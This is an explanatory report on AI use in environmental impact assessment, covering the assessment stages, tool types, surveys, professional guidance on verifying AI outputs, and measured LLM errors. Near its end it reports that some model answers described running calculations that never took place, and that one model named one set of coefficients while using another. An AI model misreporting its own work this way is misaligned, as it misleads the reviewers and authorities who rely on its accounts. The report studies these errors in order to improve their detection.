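# Independent Expert Verification of AI Outputs in Impact Assessment

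## Impact assessment and where AI is used in it

Impact assessment is the process of predicting and evaluating the consequences of a proposed action before anyone decides whether to go ahead. The action may be a single project, such as a road or a mine, or a government's plan for a whole region. The consequences include effects on nature and on people's livelihoods and health. Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is the form the law requires for certain projects. The United States passed the first national law of this kind, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in 1969, and most countries now have a similar law. The findings go into an assessment report, which some countries call an environmental statement or an environmental impact statement.

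Researchers have written about AI in impact assessment since 1990, but interest grew sharply after large language models (LLMs) arrived. LLMs are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and draft documents. For *Artificial intelligence in impact assessment*, Bond and Dusík (2025) searched the research database Scopus in November 2025 and found 237 documents on AI and EIA, 100 of them from 2024 and 2025.

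### One project from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to build twenty wind turbines on a hill where farmers graze sheep. The company is the proponent, the term for a company or public body that wants to carry out a project, and it usually pays for the assessment. It hires a consultancy, which brings in specialists, who have professional qualifications and experience in one subject, such as bats, noise or landscape. A public body called the competent authority reviews their report and decides whether to approve the project. The authority covers its own costs from public funds or application fees. Arrangements vary between countries. In the United States, a federal agency is responsible for the environmental impact statement even when the applicant pays the contractor who writes it.

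An assessment that starts late can only describe a finished design. One session chair at the 2025 conference of the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), the profession's international body, advised starting after the feasibility studies but early enough to influence the detailed design (IAIA, *Session Chair Reports*, 2025).

The first stage is screening, which decides whether the wind farm needs an assessment and of what kind. The proponent describes the project, and the authority compares its size, location and activities with the legal triggers. US federal agencies choose among three levels of review. A categorical exclusion covers types of action that do not normally have significant effects. An environmental assessment is for cases where the agency foresees no significant effect or does not know. A full environmental impact statement is for actions with a reasonably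 foreseeable significant effect. The Clean Air Task Force, an environmental group, analyzed a large but incomplete set of federal documents in *NEPA by the Numbers* (2026) and found that 91% of energy-related actions fall under categorical exclusions. Most of these actions therefore never get a detailed study, and a mistake at screening can end the inquiry before a specialist has visited the site.

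Scoping comes next. The consultancy proposes which effects to study and how, and the authority and other public agencies respond. For the wind farm, the list would probably include birds, bats, noise, views and peat soils, but not smells.

Specialists then carry out baseline studies, which record current conditions. Ecologists watch where birds fly and leave ultrasonic recorders on the hill to pick up bat calls. An acoustician measures background noise at the nearest houses. In the prediction stage, the same specialists estimate effects such as how loud the turbines would be at each house or how many birds would hit the blades in a year.

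To judge whether a predicted effect is significant, the team compares the change with legal limits and considers the sensitivity of whatever it affects. Three bat deaths a year may be significant for a small colony of a rare species but not for a common one. If an effect is significant, the team proposes mitigation, such as moving a turbine away from a woodland edge or stopping the blades on warm, still nights when bats hunt, and then judges what harm would remain.

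The consultancy assembles the specialists' chapters into the assessment report, and the proponent submits it. Residents, campaign groups and public agencies comment. The authority weighs the report and the comments, then refuses the project or approves it, usually with conditions. For the largest infrastructure projects in England and Wales, the Planning Inspectorate carries out part of this work on behalf of the responsible minister and describes the process for applicants in its *Advice Note Seven*. If the wind farm goes ahead, its effects are monitored, typically by people the proponent pays to search for carcasses under the turbines and measure the noise. The authority can act if the results breach the conditions.

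### What the different kinds of AI produce

Practitioners use the word AI for at least three sorts of tool, which leave quite different things for a person to check.

Classifiers sort images and sounds. A developer trains one on examples that people have labelled, and it then labels new material, often with a score for how well each item fits its label. On the wind farm, a classifier could label thousands of bat recordings by species. Parkin, Koch and Secilmis (2026), in *Cutting-Edge Technologies Transforming Environmental Practice*, list species identification from camera and audio files, and software that grades habitat in field photographs as intact, moderately degraded or severely degraded. The three work for two consultancies and the mapping-software company Esri, so their slides are better evidence of which tools are available than of how well they work. A checker would want to look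 at the labels and also at the recordings the software set aside as noise, since those would include any missed bats.

Predictive models estimate things nobody has measured, such as air quality between two monitoring stations or a hillside's suitability for a species. Parkin and colleagues include a wetland map of Tennessee among their cases. The national inventory had put the state's wetlands at about 1 million acres, and a model predicted nearly 800,000 more. The word "identifies" in their slide's heading about these additional acres is too strong, because the map is only a prediction about a given spot until someone examines the soil and plants there. The map could miss a wetland or show one that isn't there. An expert needs to check the predictions, the input data, and whether the model's training data came from places like the site being assessed.

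LLMs work on text and have the most varied uses. *Natural language processing in impact assessment* (Hung, Kumar and Fischer, 2026) identifies six uses from conference presentations, journal articles and webinars. The examples below come from that paper, and the right-hand column follows from what each tool produces.

| Use | Example | What a person might need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from a chosen library of documents | The Danish EA Hub | Whether the document supports the answer and is still current |
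| Drafting | A World Bank assistant that writes drafts from project documents for specialists to refine | Facts and figures, and what the draft leaves out |
| Classifying documents | Tools that compare a project description with screening criteria | Triggers that the tool missed or wrongly applied |
| Translation | A project that puts consultation material into local African languages and translates residents' comments back | Whether technical terms and objections keep their meaning |
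| Sentiment analysis | An International Finance Corporation model that labels passages on environmental and social matters as positive, negative or neutral | The labels, against the passages |
| Comparing documents | A comparison of lenders' standards with local law | Differences that the tool overlooked or made up |

Some of the library tools were already open to users, but Hung and colleagues classed many of the screening and document-analysis tools as pilot or experimental.

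In *Large Language Model-assisted EIA screening*, Cilliers, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested customised versions of OpenAI's GPT on screening and saw potential in them. The results were weaker for large, complicated proposals with several legal triggers, which are also the proposals where a wrong screening decision would do most damage. Cilliers and colleagues concluded that human oversight remained important.

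An LLM writes the project descriptions at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research site that prepares paperwork for many categorical exclusions each year. Nally, Parker and colleagues (2025) report in *Workshop Summary Report on Using AI Tools* that staff upload their documents, confirm that these contain nothing sensitive, and get a description back almost at once. The reviewer compares this description with the rules, so an activity left out of it may escape review altogether.

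Newer systems attempt whole sections of a report. An AI agent, unlike a simple chatbot, can break a task into steps, search a set of documents, extract what it needs and revise its own draft. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), another US government laboratory, worked with OpenAI to test agents on 102 drafting tasks from published environmental impact statements. Nineteen experts in fields such as biology, geology and law created the tasks. PNNL's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026) quotes the research lead as calling the results "promising" and reports his or her view that the systems still need human oversight. Both partners have an interest in the tools, and the test used finished statements, which are tidier than the material in a live project. Slides from the US Department of Energy, which sponsors the work, describe the method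 as building a skeleton template and filling in the blanks from defined sources. A specialist can then trace each filled blank to a document, but will find it harder to notice a topic that the template leaves out.

LLMs are also used at the public comment stage. The engineering firm Jacobs has built a tool that separates long submissions into individual comments, so that staff can sort and answer them. *Audit, Alignment, and Optimization of LM-Powered Subroutines* (2025), a paper on software for this purpose, lists litigation, loss of public trust and declining engagement as possible results if AI causes agencies to misconstrue or ignore what people wrote. Hung and colleagues have seen campaign groups use AI to write objection letters. An authority may therefore receive AI text from both the proponent and the objectors, and use AI to read it.

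Practitioners seem most reluctant to use AI to judge significance. Parkin and colleagues, who are otherwise enthusiastic about AI, say that it should not determine the significance of impacts, make legal determinations, or select methods and thresholds.

### How much practitioners use it

The most direct evidence comes from a small survey by Alan Bond, an academic at the University of East Anglia, and Jiří Dusík, who works on social and environmental standards at the United Nations Development Programme. They ran it between 6 August and 22 September 2025 to separate actual use of AI from pilots and aspirations. They approached three groups: people who had presented real examples of AI at IAIA's 2025 conference, the drafters of IAIA's principles on AI, and a working group on digital tools at development banks and related international agencies. The twenty respondents were seven conference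 attendees, four drafters of the principles, eight members of the working group and one person who stayed anonymous. Each rated how far they applied AI at different stages of an assessment, then answered nine open questions.

AI had made the most headway in screening. Bond and Dusík also found early use in synthesising an assessment's conclusions, and suggest that this is because the evidence there still comes from traditional methods, which limits the effect of AI's weaknesses. Only one respondent answered "always applied" for any stage, and that person works at E&S Solutions, a consultancy whose business is AI for environmental and social work. All the "often applied" answers came from the development-bank working group, except one from an academic about synthesising conclusions. Respondents expected practitioners to move from being "originators" of content to "checkers", at least for simple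 or repetitive text.

Twenty respondents are too few to show what share of the profession uses AI, and these were not a cross-section, because Bond and Dusík chose them for their involvement with AI. Both men were also on the team that drafted *Principles for Use of AI in IA* (Bingham, Bond and colleagues, 2025), and some of the respondents were their co-drafters. The answers are self-reported. Development banks mostly review assessments that borrowers have commissioned, so "often" may describe a lender's desk work more than a consultant's drafting. Still, the selection probably makes AI use look more common than it was. If even this group seldom reported routine use, such use was probably rare across the profession in the summer of 2025.

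For *From AI potentials to everyday practice*, Filipsen, Lyhne and Ravn Boess (2025) interviewed 19 consultants, officials and developers in Denmark and found strong motivation to explore AI. But in the master's thesis behind the study, *From Motivation to Implementation* (2025), Filipsen describes AI use in practice as limited.

The findings differ if AI includes older tools for data and maps. The UK's Institute of Sustainability and Environmental Professionals published advice on AI in EIA in November 2025. According to the summary in Specification Online's *The use of AI in EIAs* (2025), automation is already common in data processing and mapping but is spreading more slowly in scoping, evaluation and consultation. This is compatible with the survey's result on screening because the two count different things, but it means that "AI in impact assessment" covers more than chatbots. A review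 of 63 studies, accepted for the IAIA26 conference (2026), likewise lists predictive modelling and automated data collection among the four main applications.

More recent figures from neighbouring fields are much higher. NAEM, an association for corporate environment, health and safety managers, surveyed 109 companies for *The State of AI In EHS & Sustainability* (2026) and found that 94% use AI tools, up from 5% a few years earlier. A software company sponsored the research, and a firm counts as a user even if it has never used AI for an assessment report. In November and December 2025, the data company LightBox surveyed US practitioners of environmental due diligence, who typically check land for contamination before a sale. *The Governance Gap in AI Adoption for Environmental Due Diligence* (LightBox, 2026) reports relatively high use and a fairly even split between people who see a powerful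 productivity tool and people with serious concerns about accuracy, privacy and professional judgment. Use in impact assessment has probably also risen since the summer of 2025, but neither survey can show by how much.

### Four terms

A *hallucination* is false content that an AI system presents as fact. For example, a drafting tool might support the wind farm's bird-collision estimate with a study that does not exist. An expert witness for Canada in a youth climate trial in Vancouver admitted that he had used ChatGPT to gather references and had not checked one of them, according to The Energy Mix's *Expert’s Credibility Questioned After AI-Generated Sources Surface in Youth Climate Trial* (2026).

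An *omission* is something that the output should contain but does not. For example, an LLM might summarise the wind farm's bat surveys and leave out a rare species that the recorders detected on two nights. Every sentence in the summary may be true, so a reader can find the gap only by going back to the survey data.

*Independent verification* means that a specialist who did not produce an AI output checks it against other evidence. For example, a bat ecologist who did not run the classifier could check its results by identifying the calls in a sample of the original recordings. Reading the classifier's table to see whether it seems plausible would not count, nor would asking an LLM whether its own answer was right.

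*Professional oversight* is the wider duty of qualified people to decide where AI is used, supervise it, verify its outputs and answer for the result. On the wind farm, the lead ecologist might let a classifier sort the recordings but not judge the significance of the findings. The ecologist would also ask a colleague to check the labels, and would take responsibility for the bat chapter, including any roost it missed.

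## What the guidance asks for and how far it binds

Few rules deal directly with AI in impact assessment. Fast, Fitzpatrick and Dilay (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Impact Assessment (IA) Memo*, looked mainly at Canadian and European Union law and found no legal requirements on the subject at any level of government. Practitioners work instead with voluntary principles, professional standards, guidance from authorities and an older legal duty to use competent experts. These sources broadly agree that people must oversee what AI produces. They differ on whether the person who used the AI can also check its output, and on what happens if nobody checks it.

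### How IAIA wrote its principles

At IAIA's 2023 conference in Kuching, Malaysia, its section on emerging technology decided that the profession needed principles for AI. A small team wrote a draft, and about 125 people discussed it at a workshop in Dublin the following year. Fourteen facilitators summarised the discussions. The drafters used output from Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude to cross-check the findings, but people wrote the final synthesis. After another round of comments, the section sent the text to IAIA's board for adoption, in time for the 2025 conference in Bologna.

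Bingham and colleagues were sixteen volunteers, mostly consultants, academics and staff of the World Bank and United Nations bodies. None listed a national or local authority as an employer, so the officials who review assessment reports could have contributed only through the workshop and the comments.

The eight principles are voluntary. Bingham and colleagues describe them as guardrails for everyone involved in an assessment, including reviewers and people who comment, and not as guidance on how to apply AI principles in practice. For example, they don't specify how many bat recordings the ecologist on the wind farm should check. IAIA's *Use of AI in Impact Assessment* (2025), the web page that offers the document for download, carries the label "Best Practice". The label overstates the document's status, because the drafters expect the principles to become best practice only once the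 profession has enough experience applying them.

The drafters also intend to revise the text at least every two years because AI is changing quickly. The February 2025 edition, which IAIA was still distributing in October 2026, is therefore due for revision by February 2027. A contract that cites the principles should give the date of the edition.

### Where Principle 4 applies

Principle 4, "Expertise and Oversight", contains the request for independent verification. It first says that AI could replace, supplement or improve field studies, impact analyses and monitoring, or save time and money. The next sentence is about AI's value in "situations that are difficult to access, hazardous, or dangerous". The principle then calls professional oversight essential and ends by saying that qualified people "should conduct independent verification" of what AI tools produce "in these situations".

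It is unclear which situations the drafters meant. On a narrow reading, they meant only the hazardous or inaccessible places in the sentence before. Ordinary grammar favours this reading, because that sentence uses the word "situations" with that description attached. A specialist would then have to verify an AI count of seabirds from drone photographs of a cliff, but not an LLM's draft of the noise chapter. Singling out such places also makes sense, because if nobody has been to the cliff, there are no field notes to check the count against. Principle 5 lists incomplete data about remote places among AI's limitations, so AI may be least reliable in the places that are most dangerous for people to visit.

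On a wide reading, the request covers every use the principle mentions, including impact analyses done at a desk. Fast and colleagues read it this way, paraphrasing it to cover AI tools "used in IA processes", although they do not argue for that wording. The principle's structure gives this reading some support. Its statement that professional oversight is essential has no geographical limit, and it would be odd for the principle to begin with impact analyses and then leave them out of the check.

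The choice between the two readings of Principle 4 matters less than it first seems, because an LLM's noise chapter needs a check under either one. Under Principle 1, humans are fully responsible for AI in all assessment processes, from the decision to use it through to monitoring, and this responsibility expressly includes accuracy and the verification of sources and data. Principle 5 tells AI users to prevent errors through human oversight and requires everyone involved to look for problems such as bias and hallucinations.

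The choice does affect who carries out that check. An acoustician who prompts the LLM, checks the draft against the measurements and corrects it has probably satisfied Principles 1 and 5. On the wide reading of Principle 4, someone else with the right expertise would also have to examine the chapter.

Under Principle 3, AI may supplement recommended or regulatory methods but should not replace them unless a regulatory authority has certified the tool. This qualifies the suggestion in Principle 4 that AI could replace field studies. If official guidance calls for people to walk the hill and count birds, the walks should still take place. A consultancy that drops them to save money loses the evidence a specialist would need to check the AI's count.

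Principle 6 covers people whom AI may represent badly, such as Indigenous, marginalised or conflict-affected groups. Under this principle, practitioners should either validate the tools they use for this work or treat them as supplementary. The tools should not replace direct contact with the people affected or expert judgment. Validating a tool is different from verifying an output, because a bat classifier validated on thousands of labelled calls can still mislabel the call of a rare bat at a particular site.

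Under Principle 7, only people with professional knowledge and experience of AI should use it in an assessment. This is separate from the subject expertise in Principle 4. One specialist may have both, but understanding the classifier does not qualify someone to verify its results. They also need to be able to recognise bat calls.

The narrow reading fits the grammar of Principle 4 better, but the wide reading fits the document as a whole. The wide reading is also safer to work by, because practitioners are accountable for all their AI outputs and produce many of them, including most LLM drafts, at a desk. A client who wants a second specialist to check everything should still write that into the contract, because the consultancy could otherwise fairly reply that Principle 4 does not clearly ask for it.

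Under the guidance, specialists "should" verify AI outputs, while humans "must" bear responsibility and users "must" disclose their use of AI. The drafters do not define "should" or "must", but the difference makes verification look more like a recommendation. They also do not define "independent", which could mean independent of the tool, of the person who ran it or of the proponent.

Two of the drafters, Bond and Dusík, have published an example of their own checking. They asked a ChatGPT tool for a timeline of AI's use in the field and then searched the literature for evidence. They found support for the timeline but acknowledged that the evidence might also support other timelines they had not tested. Their check relied on published work, so it was independent of the tool but not of the people who wrote the prompt.

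### Why the drafters want verification

Bingham and colleagues do not set out a full argument for verification, but readers can piece most of one together from the principles, starting with responsibility. A person who is responsible for the bat chapter of an assessment needs grounds for believing it, and the fact that software produced it is not enough.

Principle 5 gives the practical reasons: hallucinations, bias, topics on which little knowledge exists in digital form, inattention to cultural values and tacit knowledge, unclear criteria for judging significance, and data of unknown origin. Several of these are hard to spot in a finished text. Suppose the farmers on the wind farm hill know which hollow their sheep shelter in during snow, but nobody has written it down. An LLM has no access to this knowledge, and its account of the effects on grazing may read well without it. A social specialist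 who has talked to the farmers would notice the omission.

To judge scientific validity under Principle 3, a regulator that certifies a tool has to consider its method, assumptions and uncertainty. If the tool isn't certified, someone on the project has to consider the same things when checking its results. Principle 6 adds the need to keep the public's trust, which is hard if an assessment misdescribes the people who will live with the project.

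Principle 8 concerns model collapse, the loss of accuracy that can occur when developers train AI on AI-generated material. The drafters want practitioners to keep AI output produced in assessments out of training data. They do not connect this with verification, but the two are clearly related. If a consultancy sends a mislabelled bat recording to a public wildlife database, a developer may use it to train the next classifier.

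### Four other sets of rules

Four other bodies have published rules or advice that people working on an assessment may encounter. The Institute of Sustainability and Environmental Professionals (ISEP), known until 2025 as IEMA, wrote the advice that Specification Online summarised. The Planning Inspectorate's *Use of artificial intelligence in casework evidence* applies to material sent to the Inspectorate. *Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets requirements for members of the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) worldwide. *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* (McMaster, 2026) sets requirements for people working for the US Department of the Interior, which manages large areas of public land and reviews many projects under NEPA.

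| Text | Who checks | What users disclose | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA principles (Bingham and colleagues) | Specialists, independently, at least for hazardous or inaccessible places | The tool, the date and how they used it | No penalty |
| ISEP advice (Specification Online) | People, at every stage of the assessment | Their methods, with an audit trail | It is advice, not a rule |
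| Planning Inspectorate guidance | Whoever submits the material, with a separate declaration from each expert who used AI | That they used AI, for what and how, and what checks they made | Questions from the inspector, and possibly an order to pay costs |
| RICS standard (Pullinger and Rowlands) | A qualified, named surveyor, or someone that surveyor supervises | To clients, in writing and in advance: when and why they will use AI | Disciplinary proceedings, and probably weight in court |
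| Interior Department policy (McMaster) | A person, with no stated qualifications | A note on official documents that AI helped to draft them | No stated penalty |

Only the IAIA principles explicitly call for independent verification by specialists, and nobody can enforce them. The RICS and Planning Inspectorate rules, which do have some force, let people check their own AI outputs.

Disclosure requirements also vary. Under the IAIA principles, practitioners must name the tool but need not say who checked the output, while under the Inspectorate's guidance they must describe the checks but need not name the tool. A reader needs both to judge an AI-assisted bat chapter. The IAIA principles go furthest on public consultation, where practitioners must tell participants if AI may analyse their input, let them withdraw, and require people who comment to disclose their own use of AI.

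#### ISEP's advice

Alistair Walker, a technical director at the consultancy Lanpro and lead author of ISEP's *Using AI in EIA*, told Specification Online that AI should be used within clear governance structures, with transparent methods, audit trails and human oversight at each stage of an assessment. An audit trail records the tool used, its inputs and output, who checked the output and what they changed.

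This advice avoids the puzzle in IAIA's Principle 4, because oversight at each stage includes desk work. But "human oversight" is a looser term than "independent verification", and a consultant could claim to have provided oversight by reading through an LLM's draft. Walker also wants firms to adopt AI in proportion to the project, with complex schemes that have large datasets benefiting most.

#### The Planning Inspectorate

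According to Duck's *What impact is AI having on planning systems?* (2026), the Inspectorate first published its guidance in September 2024 and updated it in February 2026. The current text applies to appeals, applications and examinations that the Inspectorate handles in England and Wales. The Welsh Government's *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026) gives separate advice for planning cases in Wales.

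People must declare their use of AI if they intentionally used it to draft or substantially rewrite text, to summarise or analyse material, or to generate or alter images. They do not need to declare spellcheckers or grammar suggestions, which Duck, a planning lawyer, says had caused confusion under earlier versions of the guidance. Duck also lists the tool's name among the things to declare, but the current guidance does not ask for it. Naming the tool would still be sensible, since it takes one line and an inspector may ask.

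On a large project, each expert who has intentionally used AI must make their own declaration, because a single statement for the whole submission is unlikely to give enough detail. For the wind farm, the bat ecologist and the acoustician would each state what they used AI for, what they checked and that they take responsibility. The Inspectorate does not ask for a second ecologist to confirm these declarations.

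The guidance includes a model declaration by a planning agent that separates human work from AI work. In the example, AI helped to research the site's history, identify relevant policies, summarise residents' comments and create an image of the proposal. The agent cross-checked these, confirmed that all quotations were genuine, and stated that AI was not used to form professional judgements on the merits. A similar division would suit an assessment report, with people judging the significance of effects.

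The rule on summaries is stricter. A local authority that uses AI to summarise the documents in a case must send the Inspectorate the originals as well, and the same applies to applicants who summarise formal consultation responses. The Inspectorate explains that a summary might omit something the inspector has to consider. With the originals, the inspector can check for omissions that a declaration of accuracy would not reveal.

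Improper use of AI may count as unreasonable behaviour and lead to an award of costs, which in English planning cases makes one party pay expenses that its behaviour caused another. Such an award is modest compared with the value of a large project. Inspectors can also ask about AI use. Duck reports that the inspector examining a proposed hydrogen plant on Teesside asked all parties whether they had used it.

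It is hard to tell how well people comply. In response to a request dated 2 October 2024, the Planning Inspectorate said it had recorded no declared uses of AI in applications for consent to construct works since January 2024. The guidance was only weeks old then, so this is weak evidence of current practice.

Many assessment reports in England go to a local council and never reach the Inspectorate, and some councils have their own rules. Mid Devon District Council's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Planning Submissions* asks applicants to declare AI that has had a material role, and leaves responsibility with the applicant, agent or relevant competent professional. A consultancy that works across England therefore has to check each council's policy.

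#### RICS

RICS regulates surveyors, who value, measure and manage land and buildings. Some of them work on assessments or advise proponents. The RICS standard, which took effect on 9 March 2026, uses "must" for mandatory requirements, including the main duties on checking, and "should" for recommended practice that may have acceptable alternatives.

The standard applies when an AI output has a material impact on a surveying service. Pullinger and Rowlands give the example of a summary that a surveyor relies on when writing a report. Surveyors first decide for themselves whether the impact is material, but RICS's Regulatory Tribunal makes the final decision, according to *Responsible use of AI*, RICS's explanatory page for members.

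When the standard applies, an appropriately qualified surveyor must write or supervise a written decision on whether the output is reliable. The decision must record any assumptions, the main concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its intended purpose. The surveyor must be named and accept responsibility for the use of the output. RICS wants a name so that one identifiable person can explain the decision later. If the surveyor concludes that an output is not usable, the client must be told in writing.

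Firms that produce large numbers of outputs do not have to examine each one, but they must check random samples at regular intervals and remain accountable for every output. Sampling would suit a classifier that has labelled 50,000 bat calls. However, the standard does not specify a sample size, and a small random sample could easily miss a species that appears on only two recordings.

The RICS standard is the most detailed of the four, but it has two limits for impact assessment. It binds only RICS members and the firms that RICS regulates, so a bat ecologist outside RICS does not have to follow it. And the surveyor discloses AI use to the client, who on most projects is the proponent. Residents and the competent authority may never learn that AI was used unless another rule requires disclosure to them.

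The standard also does not require the surveyor to compare the output with other evidence. It requires professional judgement, which it defines as knowledge, skills, experience and professional scepticism. Pollock's *Environmental Management*, a page of RICS advice on this type of work, is more specific. It recommends combining AI outputs with observations on the ground and ecological expertise. That is close to independent verification if the ecologist did not also run the tool.

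#### The Interior Department

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed Secretarial Order 3444, on AI, in September 2025. According to *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the order requires a "human-in-the-loop", a common term for a person who reviews or can override what an AI system does, and tells staff to preserve the department's "oversight and accountability". It also lists "streamlined environmental reviews" among the results the department already sees from AI. The order created the position of chief AI officer, Richards reported in *Burgum launches AI initiative at Interior Department* (2025). The officer, Jay McMaster, promised "meaningful human oversight" in the department's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025).

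McMaster's policy of February 2026 makes human oversight and review "required practice" for any generative AI output that goes into official documents, which would include an environmental impact statement. The policy does not require the reviewer to know the subject, so either a biologist or an administrator could review a chapter on bats. Training in AI is "highly encouraged" but not compulsory.

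McMaster's best practices for catching hallucinations include asking the LLM for its references and validating its responses against independent sources. Only the second is a real check, because an LLM can also invent references. The policy also encourages managers to explore rewards for accepting risk responsibly where this speeds up work, which may count against a reviewer's request for another week to check a chapter.

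The policy covers the department's employees, contractors and affiliates, but it is less clear whether it also covers a consultancy that the applicant hires and pays. McMaster sets no penalty, but poor review could still have consequences. The public may be able to obtain prompts and AI-generated content under the Freedom of Information Act, and Beveridge & Diamond expect project opponents to use concerns about AI in litigation. The firm advises businesses to make sure that the agency documents and properly supervises its AI use.

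### The older duty to use competent experts

European law already restricts who may prepare an assessment report, whether or not they use AI. Article 5(3) of the EU's EIA Directive, as amended by Directive 2014/52/EU, requires the developer (the proponent) to ensure that competent experts prepare the report. The competent authority must have, or have access to, enough expertise to examine the report. Where necessary, it must also ask the developer for further information that bears directly on the project's significant effects.

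The UK put the duty on developers into its own regulations in 2017, which also require the report to be accompanied by a statement of the experts' relevant expertise or qualifications. Neither the Directive nor the UK regulations define exactly what makes an expert competent. Millie Hartridge, a consultant at Mott MacDonald, writes in IEMA's *Competency and Certification in Impact Assessment* (2024) that the definition is deliberately loose and that competence should suit the task, so someone writing one chapter needs different skills from the person who approves the whole report. In the same journal, Mark Cope of RSK Environment writes that professional bodies commonly expect a specialist to have a relevant degree, full membership of a professional institution, practical experience, and knowledge of both the subject and EIA. Some bodies also run accreditation schemes.

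The Directive does not mention AI, so how it applies to an AI-assisted report is a matter of interpretation. Suppose an LLM drafts the wind farm's bat chapter from the survey data, and a project manager with no training in ecology tidies the prose. It would be hard to argue that a competent expert had prepared the chapter, even if the report's list of qualifications named an ecologist. The claim would be much stronger if the ecologist had checked the draft against the recordings, corrected it and taken responsibility for it. Article 5(3) thus gives proponents in the EU a legal reason to have a specialist examine AI output, although the same specialist could produce and check the output.

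The authority's side of the duty matters as much. Some respondents to Bond and Dusík's survey worried that authorities might leave the review of assessment reports entirely to AI. An authority in the EU could use an LLM to find inconsistencies in the wind farm's report. But if it neither employed nor consulted an ecologist, it would struggle to show that it had the expertise to examine the chapter on bats.

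## The errors AI makes in assessment work and who can spot them

An authority without an ecologist can still catch some kinds of AI error in a bat chapter. Five kinds matter in assessment work: invented sources, wrong calculations, unwarranted assumptions, omissions, and missing local or cultural knowledge. A careful lay reader with a search engine can expose most invented sources but will struggle to notice an omission, because there is nothing on the page to look up.

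Few researchers have measured these errors in impact assessment itself, though Cilliers and colleagues did so for screening. Other useful figures come from neighbouring fields (the environmental footprints of products, atmospheric science, and the enforcement of environmental law) and apply only roughly to assessment reports.

### Invented sources

References that an AI system invented have already turned up in published consultancy and government reports.

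The best count of AI errors in a related field comes from life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) tested eleven general-purpose LLMs on 22 tasks. Seventeen practitioners wrote 168 reviews of the answers without knowing which model had produced them. Donaldson and colleagues asked for reviewers with at least five years' experience but did not check that they had it. Where a task called for references, the reviewers marked each one as real and relevant, real but irrelevant, non-existent, or inaccessible.

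Some models invented up to 40% of their references. The reviewers found no invented references from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Mistral Large or Amazon's Nova Premier, but they saw so few from each that the true rate could be as high as about 10%. The models had no access to the web or a document library, so they produced references from training alone. A tool that searches for its sources should invent fewer, although it can still cite a real paper for a claim that the paper does not support.

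A lay reader can check whether a source exists as well as an expert can, by searching for the exact title and looking at the journal's contents page. But it often takes a specialist to judge whether a real source supports the claim. A study of bats in lowland forest may provide little evidence about bats on an open hill, and a planner would have no reason to question its relevance.

Specialists who don't look up references are no better than anyone else at spotting invented ones. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), experts read AI answers to research questions in their own fields and rarely caught invented citation details. One caught an error only because it was in the expert's own name. Once the experts had a list of error types to work through, hallucinations were among the errors they identified most often.

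The same experts did catch an invented fact that a lay reader would almost certainly have missed. When asked about "BVI noise" (blade-vortex interaction, a noise that rotor blades make), the AI system expanded the initials as "Boundary Value Problem" and gave a consistent but wrong explanation of the physics.

The quality of an answer's explanation is a poor guide to its accuracy. The LCA reviewers scored both on a scale from 1 to 4. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest average for accuracy, 2.1, but its 2.7 for explanation matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Across all eleven models, the reviewers judged that 37% of answers contained inaccurate or misleading information. The rate ranged from 25% for the best three models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1, which probably did worse because the survey displayed its working notes and its answer as one text. A single mistake was enough to fail an answer. Most answers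 had only one reviewer, so the figures don't show how far experts would have agreed.

### Wrong calculations

Lay readers can find some calculation errors by checking that totals add up, units are consistent, and figures in the summary match those in the chapter. They can also ask whether a result is physically plausible. These checks catch arithmetic slips but not the use of the wrong method.

Suppose the background noise at a farmhouse is 30 decibels for half the night and 50 for the other half. Decibels are logarithmic, so an acoustician who wants the average sound energy would convert the levels before averaging them and get about 47. An average of 40 would look right to most people, but if the chapter uses it, every later comparison with the turbines' noise will be off by about 7 decibels.

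Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, tested this kind of work on 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science. They used nine models in 16 configurations, with and without extended reasoning. Each model had to write a short program, which the researchers ran, and an answer counted as correct if it fell within 5% of the reference value. GPT-5.5 with reasoning got 97.6% right, and Qwen-2.5-72B, an older open model, got 41.1%. On a smaller set of 131 problems in hydrology, ecology, soil mechanics and environmental chemistry, the five models tested ranked in the same order as on the atmospheric problems.

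Models tended to mix up units in long calculations or lose track of how much of a substance remained after several reactions. They confused radius with diameter, and the number of particles with their mass. They also used empirical formulas in conditions where the formulas don't hold.

Ran and colleagues studied that last mistake further by changing one condition in some of the problems so that the usual method no longer applied. Configurations that had solved the original version of a problem failed the changed version between 3% and 36% of the time, depending on the configuration. The hardest changes pushed a standard approximation outside its valid range, and the nine configurations together solved only 42% of these problems. In the clearest case, seven of the nine gave exactly the wrong value that the researchers had predicted, so agreement between two LLMs is weak evidence that either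 is right.

One problem resembles the work behind an air-quality chapter. The models had to work out how pollution from a source would spread on a "totally overcast night", using a specified set of published values for the spread, the Turner coefficients. The 16 configurations had three attempts each, and only two of the 48 attempts succeeded.

- DeepSeek-V4-pro treated the air as stable because it was night. Cloud keeps the ground from cooling, so the air on a fully overcast night is neutral, and pollution disperses differently.
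- A large Qwen model got a formula wrong. In neutral air, one standard formula (not the one requested) puts the sideways spread of the plume at 0.08x/√(1 + 0.0001x), where x is the distance downwind in metres. The model calculated 0.08 times x to the power 0.9. At one kilometre the correct formula gives about 76 metres and the model's version about 40, which would nearly double the predicted concentration directly downwind.
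- GPT-5.5 did the rest of the calculation correctly but used a different set of coefficients, while its answer named the Turner ones.

GPT-5.5's error is the hardest for a checker to spot. The text names the right method and gives a believable result, so an air-quality specialist would have to read the code or repeat the calculation to discover the substitution. Ran and colleagues present the problem as an illustration and leave it out of their statistics on the hardest problems. They also found ten answers, all from smaller models, that described running a calculation that never took place.

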